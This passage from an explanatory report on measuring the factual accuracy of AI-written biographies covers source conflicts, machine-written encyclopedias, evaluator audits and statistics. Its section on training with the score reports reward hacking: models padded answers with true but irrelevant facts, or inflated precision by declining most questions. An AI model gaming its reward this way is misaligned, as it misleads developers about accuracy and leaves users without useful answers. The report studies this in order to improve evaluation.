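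A living person can answer questions that no public source covers. Holmen, for example, could have confirmed that he had three sons. Researchers should get the person's consent before generating a biography, because the text may contain a distressing accusation. They should also agree on what they will store and publish. The person's answers are good evidence about schools, jobs and birthplaces, but weaker evidence about misconduct or the importance of their work, where they have an interest in the answer. The results should therefore show which verdicts rely on the person's answers. People who volunteer may also differ from those who don't.

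Gathering evidence about a private person without consent can itself be intrusive. Zhu limited PolitNuggets to public officials because the same techniques could be used to profile private individuals.

If many claims remain unresolved, the evaluator should report them separately and give the counts for each popularity band, since an average over all subjects would hide the results for the people with the least evidence.

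A reasonable rule is to withhold a person's corrected precision when plausible values of *s* change it by more than the difference the study is meant to detect. In Vornholt's case, even values from 50% to 60% move it by 15 points, which is too much for comparing two similar models. The report should state how many people were left unscored and why, because its average will describe only people with good documentation. The separate count of unsupported accusations should still include the biographies of unscored people.

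## Scoring claims when sources disagree or are wrong

FActScore assumes that its knowledge source does not contradict itself, but Wikipedia gave both 2008 and 2009 as the start of Tim Fischer's term as ambassador. Both years may be defensible, for instance if the government named him in 2008 and he took up the post in 2009. A verifier could accept or reject either year, depending on which passage it received.

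Wikipedia contradicts itself about Sajid Nadiadwala's awards for directing *Kick*. One sentence mentions several awards, citing a news article that does not support it, while a table correctly lists only one. PerplexityAI also said there were several, and an automatic verifier would probably have accepted that claim if it had received the sentence without the table.

The claim "Gerhard Fischer is an inventor" is hard to score because it could mean that he patented a metal detector in 1931, which is easy to support, or that he invented the first one, which is easy to refute. The Wikipedia passage that Min and colleagues quote also contains a small error. It puts Alexander Graham Bell's 1881 detector about forty years before Fischer's patent, but the gap is fifty years.

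### Why annotators disagreed

Min and colleagues sorted the cases in which two annotators gave the same claim different labels.

| Cause | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The facts allow different readings | 21% | Chadwick Boseman was a producer (he produced one music video) |
| Wikipedia does not state the claim, but it is very likely | 16% | The cricketer Jack Leach "has since" joined the England Test team (he is a member, but it is unclear since when) |
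| The verdict depends on how strict the reader is | 11% | A building was the first in Edmonton with a LEED certificate for green construction (it was the first to reach LEED Gold) |
| The claim is an opinion | 21% | Boseman became a pioneer |
| Wikipedia is inconsistent | 5% | Tim Fischer's first year as ambassador |
| Two people have similar names | 5% | Carlos J. Alfonso and Carlos Alfonso |
| An annotator made a mistake | 21% | Leach bats left-handed (the evidence is in a table on the England team's page) |

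Conflicts within Wikipedia caused few of the disagreements between annotators. The annotators agreed on about 91% of labels, so disagreements caused by such conflicts affected less than half a per cent of the claims that two people checked. The real number of conflicts must be higher, because two annotators who read the same wrong sentence would agree.

### How often Wikipedia contradicts itself

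In *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025) present CLAIRE, a program that takes one fact from Wikipedia and searches the rest of the encyclopedia for anything that contradicts it. A language model alternates between searching and judging, so it can run new searches based on what it has read. It can also look up how two people with the same name differ. CLAIRE then gives the fact a score between 0 and 1, and a person makes the final decision.

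Semnani and colleagues drew 700 facts at random from a copy of English Wikipedia dated 1 November 2024. CLAIRE flagged 44 as potentially inconsistent, and people confirmed 23, or 3.3% of the sample (99% confidence interval 1.6% to 5.0%). The researchers call this figure a lower bound because CLAIRE can miss contradictions. Their rates by subject, such as 17.7% for history and 5.6% for mathematics, count potential inconsistencies, not confirmed ones.

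Almost half of the 44 flags were false alarms. Common causes were rounded numbers, facts from different periods, differences of opinion and namesakes. For example, Wikipedia lists two Jonathan Brownings from the same family of gunmakers, one born in 1805 and the other, apparently his son, in 1859.

In a larger collection of 331 confirmed contradictions, 55% concerned numbers, and in 23% the numbers differed by only one, as with Tim Fischer's term. In one of the larger differences, the article on Oscar Niemeyer said the architect Lúcio Costa was 29 in 1936, but Costa's own article gives his date of birth as 27 February 1902, which would make him 34.

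The 3.3% is the share of facts that conflict with something else in Wikipedia, not the share that are wrong. Costa's correct date of birth conflicts with his wrong age, so both count as inconsistent. A wrong fact that nothing else in Wikipedia contradicts does not count.

The data used to test fact-checking programs also contains contradictions. In FEVEROUS, a collection of claims with evidence from Wikipedia's text and tables, Semnani and colleagues found that 7.3% of the claims labelled as supported conflicted with something elsewhere in Wikipedia. One concerned François de Bourbon-Montpensier, who received the title of Châtellerault in 1515. A Wikipedia table dates the title to 1492, the year he was born. A program that found the table first could follow its evidence faithfully and still reject a correct claim.

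Contradictions in the source mattered little when evaluating the models of 2023, which got a large share of their claims wrong. With a model like GPT-5, for which OpenAI reported an error rate below 3%, these contradictions can be about as common as the model's errors.

Programs cannot yet sort out these conflicts alone. CLAIRE correctly classified 69.3% of the facts in a test set where 59% were consistent, only about ten percentage points better than calling every fact consistent. It is more useful as an assistant to human editors, as eight experienced Wikipedia editors found 65% more inconsistencies per hour with it than with their usual tools.

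### Four kinds of conflict

The right verdict depends on why the sources conflict. Suppose a biography correctly describes a living politician as a minister, but the evaluator's 2023 copy of Wikipedia describes her as a deputy minister. The copy is out of date, so it cannot refute the claim. The evaluator should look for newer evidence and mark the claim unresolved if there is none. This applies to anything that can change, such as a job, a marriage or whether somebody is alive, but not to a date of birth, for which a source from 1950 may be as good as a recent one.

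An outdated source can also support a claim that is now false. "Tim Fischer is the Australian ambassador to the Holy See" was true in 2010 but has been false since his term ended in 2012. An old page supports the claim, but if it appears in a biography written today, the verdict should be "contradicted". *LLMPEDIA* warns that claims it marks as supported may not stay true.

When a clerical error causes a disagreement, the evaluator should find out which version is right and judge the claim by that. Arithmetic shows that Costa was 34 in 1936, so a biography that gives that age deserves credit, and one that says 29 is wrong even though it matches a Wikipedia sentence. If nothing shows which version contains the error, as may happen when the two versions give neighbouring years, the claim stays unresolved.

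Reliable sources sometimes disagree. Two historians who have read the same letters might date Edda Vornholt's move to Oslo to different years, each with good reasons. A claim that gives either year should not be scored simply as "supported" or "contradicted". *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), which checks Google's AI-generated search summaries against the pages they cite, labels a claim "ambiguous" if different parts of the cited material give it conflicting support. A separate label is better than counting such claims as unresolved, because a disputed claim should be fixed by describing the dispute.

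The most dangerous conflicts arise when a source contains a made-up claim. On 26 May 2005, an unregistered editor created a Wikipedia article about the American journalist John Seigenthaler, falsely stating that he had been a suspect in the assassinations of President John F. Kennedy and of Robert Kennedy, for whom he had once worked. The article stayed uncorrected until September. The editor later admitted writing it as a joke.

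A FActScore check against a July 2005 copy of Wikipedia would have marked the accusation as supported. The correct verdict now is "contradicted", since the author has admitted making it up. A careful evaluator could not have known that at the time, but could have noticed that the accusation's only source was an anonymous editor. The lack of newspaper coverage was also strong evidence against it, because newspapers were unlikely to have overlooked such a suspicion about a prominent journalist for forty years.

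### Many pages with one origin

If ten websites had copied the Seigenthaler article that summer, a search would have returned eleven pages that appeared to strongly confirm its accusation, even though all of them depended on one person's joke.

Suppose a claim has a 50% chance of being true before anyone checks it, and a certain kind of page is eight times as likely to contain the claim if it is true as if it is false. One such page raises the probability to 8 ÷ 9, or 89%. Three independently researched pages raise it to 512 ÷ 513, or 99.8%. If two of the three merely copied the third, the probability remains 89%. An evaluator that treats copied pages as independent evidence will therefore be far too confident.

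Shared mistakes are a good sign of copying. Wikipedia's article on the Mejia Thermal Power Station in India contained the phrase "Commissioned on 1996", and so did the article in Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by a language model. Two writers could report the same year independently, but they are unlikely to make the same grammatical mistake. *What did Elon change?* (Triedman and Mantzarlis, 2025) gives this as an example of text that Grokipedia reproduced without attribution.

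An evaluator can also exclude known copies in advance. When *LLMPEDIA* checks claims against the web, it blocks Wikipedia and its mirrors and searches only 133 approved sites. The query is just the subject's name, so the wording of the text being tested cannot bias the search towards pages that agree with it. Limiting the search to approved sites reduces coverage. For 122 of 433 subjects without a Wikipedia article, those sites had no usable page.

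### Machine-written encyclopedias as evidence

Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia on 27 October 2025, with about 885,000 articles. xAI's language model, Grok, writes the articles and chooses the citations. Readers can suggest corrections but cannot edit the text. Such pages look like independent reference works and can easily turn up in an evaluator's search results.

Triedman and Mantzarlis downloaded almost all of Grokipedia within days of its launch and compared it with Wikipedia. 56% of the articles carried a notice that the content was adapted from Wikipedia. The others were less similar to Wikipedia on average but still contained some copied passages. Only about one citation in 100,000 led to Wikipedia or a related site, so a program that traced copies through citations would miss nearly all of them.

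Wikipedia's editors keep a list of websites whose reliability they have discussed. Among the rewritten Grokipedia articles, which lack the notice, 11.7% cited at least one site that these editors had blacklisted, compared with 0.9% of the matching Wikipedia articles. Wikipedia can be expected to do better by its own rules, and Triedman works part-time for Wikimedia Enterprise, although the study was independent of it. But outside ratings of website quality gave a similar result. Sites with very low ratings made up only 0.03% of citations in Grokipedia, but that was three times their share in Wikipedia. In a random sample of articles, biographies and articles on politics, society and history were also more likely to have been rewritten.

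*Epistemic Substitution* (Mehdizadeh, Khazaee and Hilbert, 2025) compares 1,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles with their Grokipedia counterparts. The articles were collected in September 2026, when Grokipedia relied less directly on Wikipedia's text. A language model classified nearly 600,000 citations by type of source. Academic works made up about 27% of Wikipedia's citations and 10% of Grokipedia's. The share of user-generated content, such as personal blogs and forum comments, was 4.9 times as high in Grokipedia.

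Triedman and Mantzarlis had found the opposite for academic sources, which were more common among Grokipedia's 100 most-cited websites than among Wikipedia's. Besides the studies' different dates, their different methods probably explain much of this disagreement. Mehdizadeh and colleagues classified each cited work rather than the website hosting it, so a scholarly book on Google Books counted as academic. About 10% of Wikipedia's citations link to books on Google Books or the Internet Archive. Both studies found more user-generated content in Grokipedia than in Wikipedia.

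Neither study measured accuracy, since a blog can be right about a birthplace that a newspaper gets wrong. *LLMPEDIA* checked individual claims, using the 1,000 most-edited Wikipedia articles that had a Grokipedia counterpart. It compared Grokipedia with articles its own project had generated from a model's memory. The figures are percentages of claims.

| Articles | Evidence | Supported | Contradicted | Unresolved |
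|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grokipedia | Wikipedia | 79.1 | 1.8 | 19.1 |
| Grokipedia | Approved websites | 73.4 | 1.7 | 24.9 |
| LLMpedia | Wikipedia | 86.0 | 0.8 | 13.3 |
| LLMpedia | Approved websites | 76.3 | 0.7 | 23.0 |

Grokipedia's wording was much closer to Wikipedia's, but Wikipedia supported a smaller share of its claims, so similar wording is a poor sign of accuracy. The comparison needs some caution because the researchers were testing their own system against a competitor, and because they extracted at most ten claims per article, although Grokipedia's articles averaged more than 7,000 words. The shares of claims judged contradicted may be too high for both systems, since a human reviewer accepted at most 24 of 33 such verdicts in a sample checked against Wikipedia.

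Even when a source's contradiction rate is below 2%, its pages are useful as evidence only if their mistakes are independent of those in the biography. LLMpedia's website includes about a million articles by GPT-5-mini, each with a permanent address, and nobody has checked most of them. An evaluator that uses one of these articles to check a biography by GPT-5-mini has only compared the model with itself. The project warns that its encyclopedia is not a reference work and that the existence of an article does not prove that its subject exists.

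A different model gives only partial protection, because many models learned from the same texts, including Wikipedia. Grokipedia can also influence Wikipedia. According to Mehdizadeh and colleagues, Leung and Strumpf found that Wikipedia biographies with a Grokipedia counterpart received more human edits after Grokipedia's launch. An evaluator can therefore no longer assume that the two encyclopedias develop separately, although the additional edits do not show that editors copied from Grokipedia.

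Evaluators should use machine-written pages only to find other sources. If Grokipedia cites a newspaper report, they should open the report and judge that. They should check serious accusations on Wikipedia the same way, but there they can also use the public revision history to see when a sentence appeared and whether an established editor added it.

### Tests with polluted evidence

Eletter and colleagues tested what happens when some of the evidence is deliberately false. Their benchmark, QIMG-7, has 110 questions, including 20 biography prompts from the FActScore study. For each question, they prepared genuine text passages, versions with altered or invented facts, and both genuine and manipulated images. A model answered using this material, and a second model compared the answer with trusted evidence.

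GPT-4o-mini's answers had an average support score of 0.908 out of 1 with genuine text, but only 0.490 with polluted text. The polluted passages were still about the right subject, so a relevance check would not have removed them.

The researchers then tried several ways of deciding when to trust the evidence. In the most successful, the model wrote one answer from memory, one from the text alone and one from text and images. A further step rated the text's reliability and used the answer from memory if the text seemed weak, suspicious or contradictory. This method raised the average score across genuine and polluted text from 0.699 to 0.816. A simpler method that used only the retrieved text scored 0.800, which was not significantly worse.

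QIMG-7 tests models that write answers, but a verifier that judges claims against altered passages faces much the same problem. Relying on memory works less well for a verifier, because its memory is least useful for claims about obscure people and may contain the same mistake as the biography. A verifier that judges its evidence unreliable should therefore mark the claim unresolved and pass it to a person.

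### Working through a conflict

Suppose that a biography gives 1978 as the year of Edda Vornholt's death, and a search returns five pages.

| Page | Published | Year of death | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice by a botanical society | 1987 | 1987 | Written by colleagues |
| Encyclopedia article | 2019 | 1987 | Cites the notice |
| Amateur family tree | 2021 | 1978 | None given |
| List of plant collectors | 2022 | 1978 | Cites the family tree |
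| Machine-written encyclopedia | 2026 | 1978 | Cites the list |

A majority vote would accept 1978 by three pages to two. Under VeriScore's rules the conflict would make the claim inconclusive. A closer look gives a clearer answer:

1. **Date the evidence.** Record when each page was written as well as when the search took place. Here the notice's age is no weakness, because a year of death does not change. For the question of who runs the society today, it would be useless.
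2. **Trace copies to their origin.** Follow the citations and look for shared wording and shared mistakes. The five pages have only two origins, the notice and the family tree, and each counts once.
3. **Rank the origins by closeness to the event.** Vornholt's colleagues wrote the notice in the year she died. The family tree appeared 34 years later and has no stated basis, and its author may simply have swapped two digits. The claim is contradicted.

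A death certificate would outrank the notice, so the verdict would change if the family tree reproduced one. Sources closer to an event are usually, though not always, more reliable. A newspaper report from the day of an arrest is closer to the event than a history of the case, but it cannot include a later acquittal. People who took part in an event may also have reasons to lie about it.

Evaluators should also judge whether a source said something separately from whether it is true. "A newspaper reported in 1951 that Vornholt had falsified specimens" contains one claim about the newspaper and another about Vornholt. A copy of the newspaper is enough to check the first claim but may not be enough to check the second. PerplexityAI missed this distinction when it copied a journalist's praise of Chadwick Boseman as if it were fact. The sentence would have been an accurate report of an opinion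 if it had named the journalist.

Claims about what a source says need a separate total from the claims the source makes. Otherwise a model could raise its precision by putting "according to some websites" in front of every rumour, since nearly every rumour appears on some website. If the biography reports an accusation, the evaluator should give credit for the attribution and record the accusation itself as supported, contradicted, disputed or unresolved. If the accusation lacks support, the evaluator should also include it in the separate count of unsupported accusations.

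## Testing the evaluator and reporting its score

An automatic evaluator produces thousands of verdicts, and people read very few of them. To find out how far to trust the rest, researchers audit a sample by having people judge the same claims and counting how often the verdicts match.

It is better to sample the claims an evaluator accepted separately from those it rejected. If it accepts 95% of a model's claims, a random sample of 300 would include only about 15 rejections, too few to estimate how often its rejections are wrong. The people labelling the claims should not see the evaluator's verdicts, which could sway them in doubtful cases. The audit should also report accuracy separately for each group, because wrong acceptances raise a biography's score and wrong rejections lower it.

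### An audit of 300 claims

Amatya and colleagues audited VeriScore by having two of their team independently label the same 300 claims, 50 from the untrained model and 50 from each of the five trained versions. Of these, 200 came from biographies and 100 from answers to general factual requests. VeriScore had accepted about half of the claims. Among both the accepted claims and the rest, about half were relevant to the prompt.

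For each claim, the annotators saw the prompt, the surrounding sentences and up to ten search results, but not the automatic labels. They could not use their own knowledge or search further. They chose between "supported", "not supported" and "cannot tell". In the comparison, "cannot tell" counted as "not supported", as it does in VeriScore.

Both annotators gave a usable label to 261 claims, and they agreed on 203 of these, or 78%. VeriScore agreed with one annotator 80% of the time and with the other 75%, so by this measure it did about as well as a person. But among the 203 claims they agreed on, the annotators confirmed 97% of VeriScore's acceptances and only 65% of its rejections.

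These rates can be applied to the untrained model's biographies, which had a measured precision of 35.1%:

| VeriScore's verdict | Share of claims | Share of these that people would call supported | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 35.1% | 97% | 34.0% |
| Rejected | 64.9% | 35% | 22.7% |
| **Total** | 100% | | **about 57%** |

The 57% is only an illustration. A third of the audited claims did not come from biographies, and a sixth came from FAITH, which wrote hardly any. About half of the accepted claims in the sample were irrelevant, compared with roughly one in eight in the untrained model's biographies. If VeriScore judges general statements more or less accurately than personal details, its rates for real biographies will differ. Weighting each kind of claim by how often it occurs in biographies would fix this, but the published rates are unweighted. They also leave out every claim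 on which the annotators disagreed, which were probably the hardest.

The sample was also small. The published percentages imply that only about 80 of the 203 claims were rejections, so the 65% has a margin of error of about ten points either way. Because of that error alone, the corrected precision could be anywhere from 50% to 64%. Most of the uncertainty comes from the rejected claims, so a future audit should devote most of its labels to them.

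The shares of accepted and rejected claims that are actually supported also cannot be carried over to a better model. In the table, VeriScore accepts about 60% of the supported claims and 2% of the others. If it did the same for a model whose claims were 90% supported, it would accept 54% of them, and 79% of its rejections would be wrong instead of 35%. Correcting the 54% with the old shares would give 69%, far below the true 90%. Each new model therefore needs its own audit, or at least a check that the old shares still hold.

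An audit like this tests only the verifier, because the annotators saw the same search results as VeriScore and would not have seen an obituary that the search failed to return. To test the whole evaluator, people have to do their own searches. Monperrus, who describes himself as not widely known, went further and used his own life as the reference. He asked several models for a "biography of Martin Monperrus", marked the errors himself, and then tested whether other models could find them. He could recognise mistakes that no web page would contradict, but biographies of one person cannot show how often an evaluator errs in general.

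### Resampling people instead of claims

Even a perfect evaluator would give a different score for a different set of people, and a confidence interval should show how much the score would vary. People often miscalculate this interval by treating every claim as independent. The untrained model made about 13,500 claims in 490 biographies. If those claims were independent, the margin of error for the share supported would be only about 0.8 percentage points.

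The real margin is wider because claims about one person are correlated. With *m* claims per person and a correlation of *ρ* between them, the variance grows by a factor of about

1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*.

Here *m* is 27.6. If *ρ* were 0.2, the factor would be 6.3. The 13,500 claims would then carry as much information as about 2,100 independent ones, and the margin would be 2.1 points.

Researchers can use the bootstrap to calculate a confidence interval without estimating *ρ*. A program draws 490 people at random from the original 490, allowing repeats, and keeps each person's biography whole. It calculates the average precision, then repeats the process, perhaps 10,000 times. The range containing the middle 95% of these averages is the confidence interval.

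A comparison of two models should use a paired bootstrap, in which each draw uses the same people for both models. Some people are easier than others for every model to write about. If one model scores 90%, 70%, 40% and 20% on four people and another scores 94%, 73%, 45% and 24%, their separate intervals would overlap almost completely, although the second model did better on all four. The paired bootstrap resamples the difference for each person, and these differences range only from three to five points.

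Amatya and colleagues used the paired bootstrap to compare the five training methods on long answers. In a separate paired test, FactAlign's gain of 2.7 points on general questions had a 95% interval of 1.3 to 4.2. When they scored one unchanged model twice, the interval for the difference was −2.1 to 5.0, so a gain of 2.7 points between separate evaluations could have been noise.

They also corrected for the number of comparisons. If five useless training methods each have an independent 5% chance of looking significant, the chance that at least one does is about 23%. Holm's correction multiplies the smallest of the five *p*-values by five, the next by four, and so on, before comparing them with 5%.

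Amatya and colleagues trained each method only once, so their intervals do not show how much the results would vary between training runs. Resampling people also does not remove an evaluator's bias. If VeriScore rejects too many supported claims, adding more people will narrow the interval, but the score will still be too low.

### Correcting many automatic scores with a few human ones

People can check a few biographies carefully, and a program can check thousands less reliably. Prediction-powered inference combines the two. It measures how far the program is off on the biographies that people have checked, then corrects the program's average over all the others:

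estimate = average automatic score on the large set + average of (human score − automatic score) on the small set.

Suppose a program gives 5,000 biographies an average score of 41%. People check another 100, chosen at random from the same population, and score them 12 points higher on average than the program does. Adding this difference to the program's average gives an estimate of 53%.

Adding automatic scores reduces the margin of error more when the gap between human and automatic scores varies less. If the human scores have a standard deviation of 30 points, 100 human-scored biographies alone give a margin of error of 5.9 points. If the gap has a standard deviation of 12 points and the automatic scores have a standard deviation of 28, the combined estimate has a margin of 2.5 points. Reaching that margin with human labels alone would take about 560 biographies. At the FActScore study's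 rate of $4 per biography, using the automatic scores saves about $1,800.

A program that always scores 12 points too low is ideal here, because the correction removes a constant error completely. A program is much less useful if its errors vary widely from person to person, even if they average to zero. A refinement called PPI++ multiplies the automatic scores by a weight *λ* in both parts of the formula. With *λ* = 1 the formula is unchanged, and with *λ* = 0 the automatic scores have no effect. Choosing *λ* from the labelled data limits how much a poor program can worsen the estimate.

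*Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* extends the method to several automatic judges with different prices. It uses an optimisation program to set how many times to call each judge or combination of judges within a fixed budget. One test measured how many listed facts Gemini 2.5 Pro's biographies of 524 computer scientists were consistent with. The cheap judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite. Several copies of it considered each fact, and another copy read their reasons and answered "yes", "no" or "uncertain". If the answer was still "uncertain" after the last round, a coin flip decided between "yes" and "no".

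With 250 human labels, the new method had a smaller error at every budget tested than the labels alone or older methods of adding automated verdicts. At the largest budgets, its nominal 95% intervals were slightly too narrow, containing the target about 94% of the time. With only ten labels, coverage fell well below 95%, so a handful of human labels is not enough for reliable intervals.

However, the expensive labels came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had also written the biographies, rather than from people. The correction can therefore remove differences between the small judge and the large one, but not mistakes that the large one makes as both writer and judge. The same study found that when Gemini 2.5 Pro judged solutions to mathematics problems, letting it think longer made its verdicts more accurate but did not remove the systematic error in its estimate of how many solutions were right.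 Correcting the estimate with labelled examples removed that error.

The formula assumes independent observations, so for biographies it should use one score per person. A deliberately balanced sample, such as the 300 claims in the VeriScore audit, needs to be weighted before it is used to calculate the correction.

### When the score becomes a training target

Developers can also train a model with an evaluator by rewarding answers that score well. The model may then learn to get higher scores without becoming more accurate or useful, which is called reward hacking.

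Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, introduced the method that Amatya and colleagues call FactGRPO. The model writes four answers to each prompt, and training makes answers more likely if their reward is above the group's average and less likely if it is below. VeriScore took about two minutes per answer, too slow for this, so they built a version that takes less than five seconds. With *S* supported claims out of *T*, the reward is

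*S* ÷ (*T* + 1) + *λ* log(1 + *S*) + *μJ*.

The first term is close to precision, and the second rewards detail. *J* is 1 if a language model rates the answer above the untrained model's, and 0 otherwise. An answer in the wrong format gets −1.

They added the last term after an early version without it answered "Who is Leon Wildes?" by calling him an immigration attorney, saying that details of his work were not readily available, and then listing many correct facts about immigration law.

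Adding true statements that aren't about the subject can raise a biography's score. If a biography of Edda Vornholt has 4 supported claims out of 10, the first term is 4 ÷ 11, or 0.36. Adding ten true statements about how mosses grow would raise it to 14 ÷ 21, or 0.67. With *μ* set to 0.1, as in the main version, losing the judge's preference would lower the score by only 0.1.

Chen and colleagues trained versions of the model with different parts of the reward. The table gives averages over six sets of prompts, one of which asks for biographies. The win rate is the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the untrained model's.

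| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 45.0 | 23.5 | 50.0 |
| Precision only | 69.7 | 30.0 | 43.5 |
| Precision and detail (*λ* = 0.01) | 74.5 | 38.3 | 36.9 |
| Precision and preference | 68.1 | 29.0 | 54.4 |
| All three (*λ* = 0.01) | 67.1 | 32.8 | 51.8 |
| All three (*λ* = 0.1) | 67.0 | 44.2 | 45.7 |

The version with the highest precision had the lowest win rate. It also made more supported claims than the untrained model, so checking the number of claims would not have revealed the problem. Chen and colleagues found that its answers contained more general statements that were true but less relevant to the question.

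Amatya and colleagues saw the same behaviour in biographies. Besides writing about garden designers instead of Diego Suarez, their model answered a request for a biography of the humorist Shaolin with facts about the Shaolin Temple in China, which scored 0.84 on the first term. Asked about Alexandre Hohagen, it explained the origins of his first name and surname and scored 0.75. These answers came from a training run that mistakenly left out the preference term. The model from a second run with the full reward behaved much the same. The judge preferred about a third of its answers, which added only 0.03 to an average reward of about 0.3.

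The 36% of biographies with supported but irrelevant claims came from that second run. This figure is weaker evidence of reward hacking than it seems, because the share reached about 46% for other methods that wrote long answers. The answers about temples and surnames are better evidence, and so is the way the reward rose with the number of irrelevant claims.

A filter that stops giving credit for irrelevant claims changes the comparison with the untrained model. The table shows precision in per cent.

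| Model | Biographies | Biographies, filtered | General requests | General requests, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 35.1 | 28.3 | 61.8 | 49.1 |
| FactGRPO | 34.2 | 30.1 | 62.4 | 47.1 |

The filter puts FactGRPO ahead on biographies and behind on general requests, though none of these differences is statistically significant. In the audit, the annotators agreed that 99% of the claims the filter kept were relevant, but that only 55% of those it removed were irrelevant, so the true drops are probably smaller.

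None of the five training methods gave a substantial gain on the common test. FactGRPO's accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, fell from 42% to 23%.

Chen and colleagues reported that training raised biography precision from 25.9% to 47.1%. In Amatya and colleagues' first run, it rose from 35.8% to 36.9%. This smaller gain does not refute the original result, because Amatya and colleagues used about a tenth of the training steps and adjusted a small add-on to the model instead of all its weights. Both groups used VeriScore, but their prompts and verification set-ups differed, and their scores for the same model were ten points apart before training. Because of the cost, Chen and colleagues did not have people check their results.

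A score can also rise because a model refuses more. On 500 short questions, the accuracy of KnowRL's released model rose from 2.0% before training to 5.7% after, counting only the questions it answered. The share of questions it declined rose from 10% to 93%, and its correct answers fell from nine to two.

Other rewards are designed to close such gaps. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) combines a checklist of facts prepared in advance with a general quality score and a penalty for long or repetitive answers. A checklist should make it harder to earn credit with facts about surnames, but the model may learn to cover only what is on the list. Whatever the reward, the final test should use an evaluator with a different design from the one used in training. Chen and colleagues trained with one version of VeriScore and tested with another, which guards against the quirks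 of a particular verifier model but not against a weakness that both versions share.

### How developers report biography scores

OpenAI and xAI have both published results on FActScore's biography prompts as error rates. FActScore originally measures precision, so higher is better, but in xAI's announcement of Grok 4.1 a "lower score is better". VentureBeat reported that the model "scored 2.97% on FActScore", which readers who knew the original measure could have taken to mean that almost everything it wrote was unsupported. TechRepublic's *Grok 4.1 Now Available to All Users* correctly called the figure an error rate.

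The table lists the published error rates, in per cent, for models from 2025. It therefore shows how developers report such scores, but not how accurate the newest models are.

| Model | Biographies without search | Biographies with search | Real user questions with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (reasoning version) | 3.7 | 1.0 | 4.5 |
| o3 | 24.2 | 5.7 | 12.7 |
| Grok 4.1 | – | 2.97 | 4.22 |
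| Grok 4 Fast | – | 9.89 | 12.09 |

The OpenAI rows come from three charts in the GPT-5 system card: *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*, *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)* and *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*. The placement of Grok's biography scores is inferred. xAI presents them in a passage about fast models with search tools, so the models could probably search while writing.

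Search makes a large difference. Grok 4.1's 2.97% is probably best compared with GPT-5's 1.0%, measured with search. Comparing it with GPT-5's 3.7%, measured without search, would make Grok look more accurate. Even the closer comparison is doubtful, since each company ran its own tests with its own graders. OpenAI's figures also differ between documents. The system card gives 3.7% for GPT-5 without search, while OpenAI's page for developers from the same month gives 2.8%.

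Both companies' models made more errors on real questions than on biographies, so a low error rate on FActScore's prompts is a poor guide to how often users will read something wrong. For real conversations, OpenAI also published the number of correct claims per answer, 7.2 for GPT-5 and 7.7 for o3. Publishing this number is good practice because it shows that GPT-5 did not cut its error rate by nearly two thirds simply by saying much less.

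The biography charts have no such count and no abstention rate. Another test in the system card shows why the abstention rate matters. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the smaller model gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 26% of the questions wrong and 22% right, while its predecessor o4-mini answered 75% wrong and 24% right. So gpt-5-thinking-mini must have declined about half the questions, and o4-mini almost none.

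OpenAI does not say whether biography claims that its grader marks "unsure" count in the total. If 73 of 100 claims were true, 4 false and 23 unsure, the error rate would be 4% if the unsure claims counted and 5.2% if they didn't. Precision over all 100 claims would be 73%. Under the grading instructions, a claim is also relevant if its subject is related to something in the prompt, so true statements about garden designers might count in an answer about "Diego Suarez (garden designer)".

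OpenAI did check its grader for real conversations. People agreed with it on 75% of claims, and OpenAI concluded from the disagreements that the grader tended to find more real errors than they did. The 75% is hard to interpret without knowing how OpenAI chose the claims. The grader marked at most 12.9% of any model's claims wrong, so 25% disagreement in a random sample would mean that people had rejected many claims that the grader accepted. That fits badly with OpenAI's conclusion, so the sample may well have contained extra claims that the grader had marked wrong. Separate agreement rates for accepted and rejected claims would resolve this. The check also did not cover the o3 grader that scored the biographies.

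In a later addendum to the card, on sensitive conversations, OpenAI measured hallucination with SimpleQA. Its short questions are easier to grade and have agreed answers, but they do not test what a model writes when it has to fill a page about someone it knows little about.

### What a report should state

A reader can interpret a biography score only if the report states:

- **The measure:** whether it is precision or an error rate, and how it counts unresolved, irrelevant and repeated claims.
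- **The writing model:** its exact version, the prompt, and whether it could search while writing.
- **The people:** how many there were, how the researchers chose them, and the score for each band of fame.
- **The evaluator:** the models and instructions that split and checked the text, and the knowledge source with its date.
- **The amount written:** the abstention rate and the average numbers of claims and supported claims per biography.
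- **The uncertainty:** a confidence interval based on people, and a paired one for any comparison between models.
- **The audit:** how the researchers drew the claims, who labelled them, and how often the evaluator was right about accepted and rejected claims separately.
- **The training:** whether the developers trained the model on this evaluator or a similar one.
- **Serious accusations:** how many biographies contained an unsupported claim of a crime or other grave misconduct.
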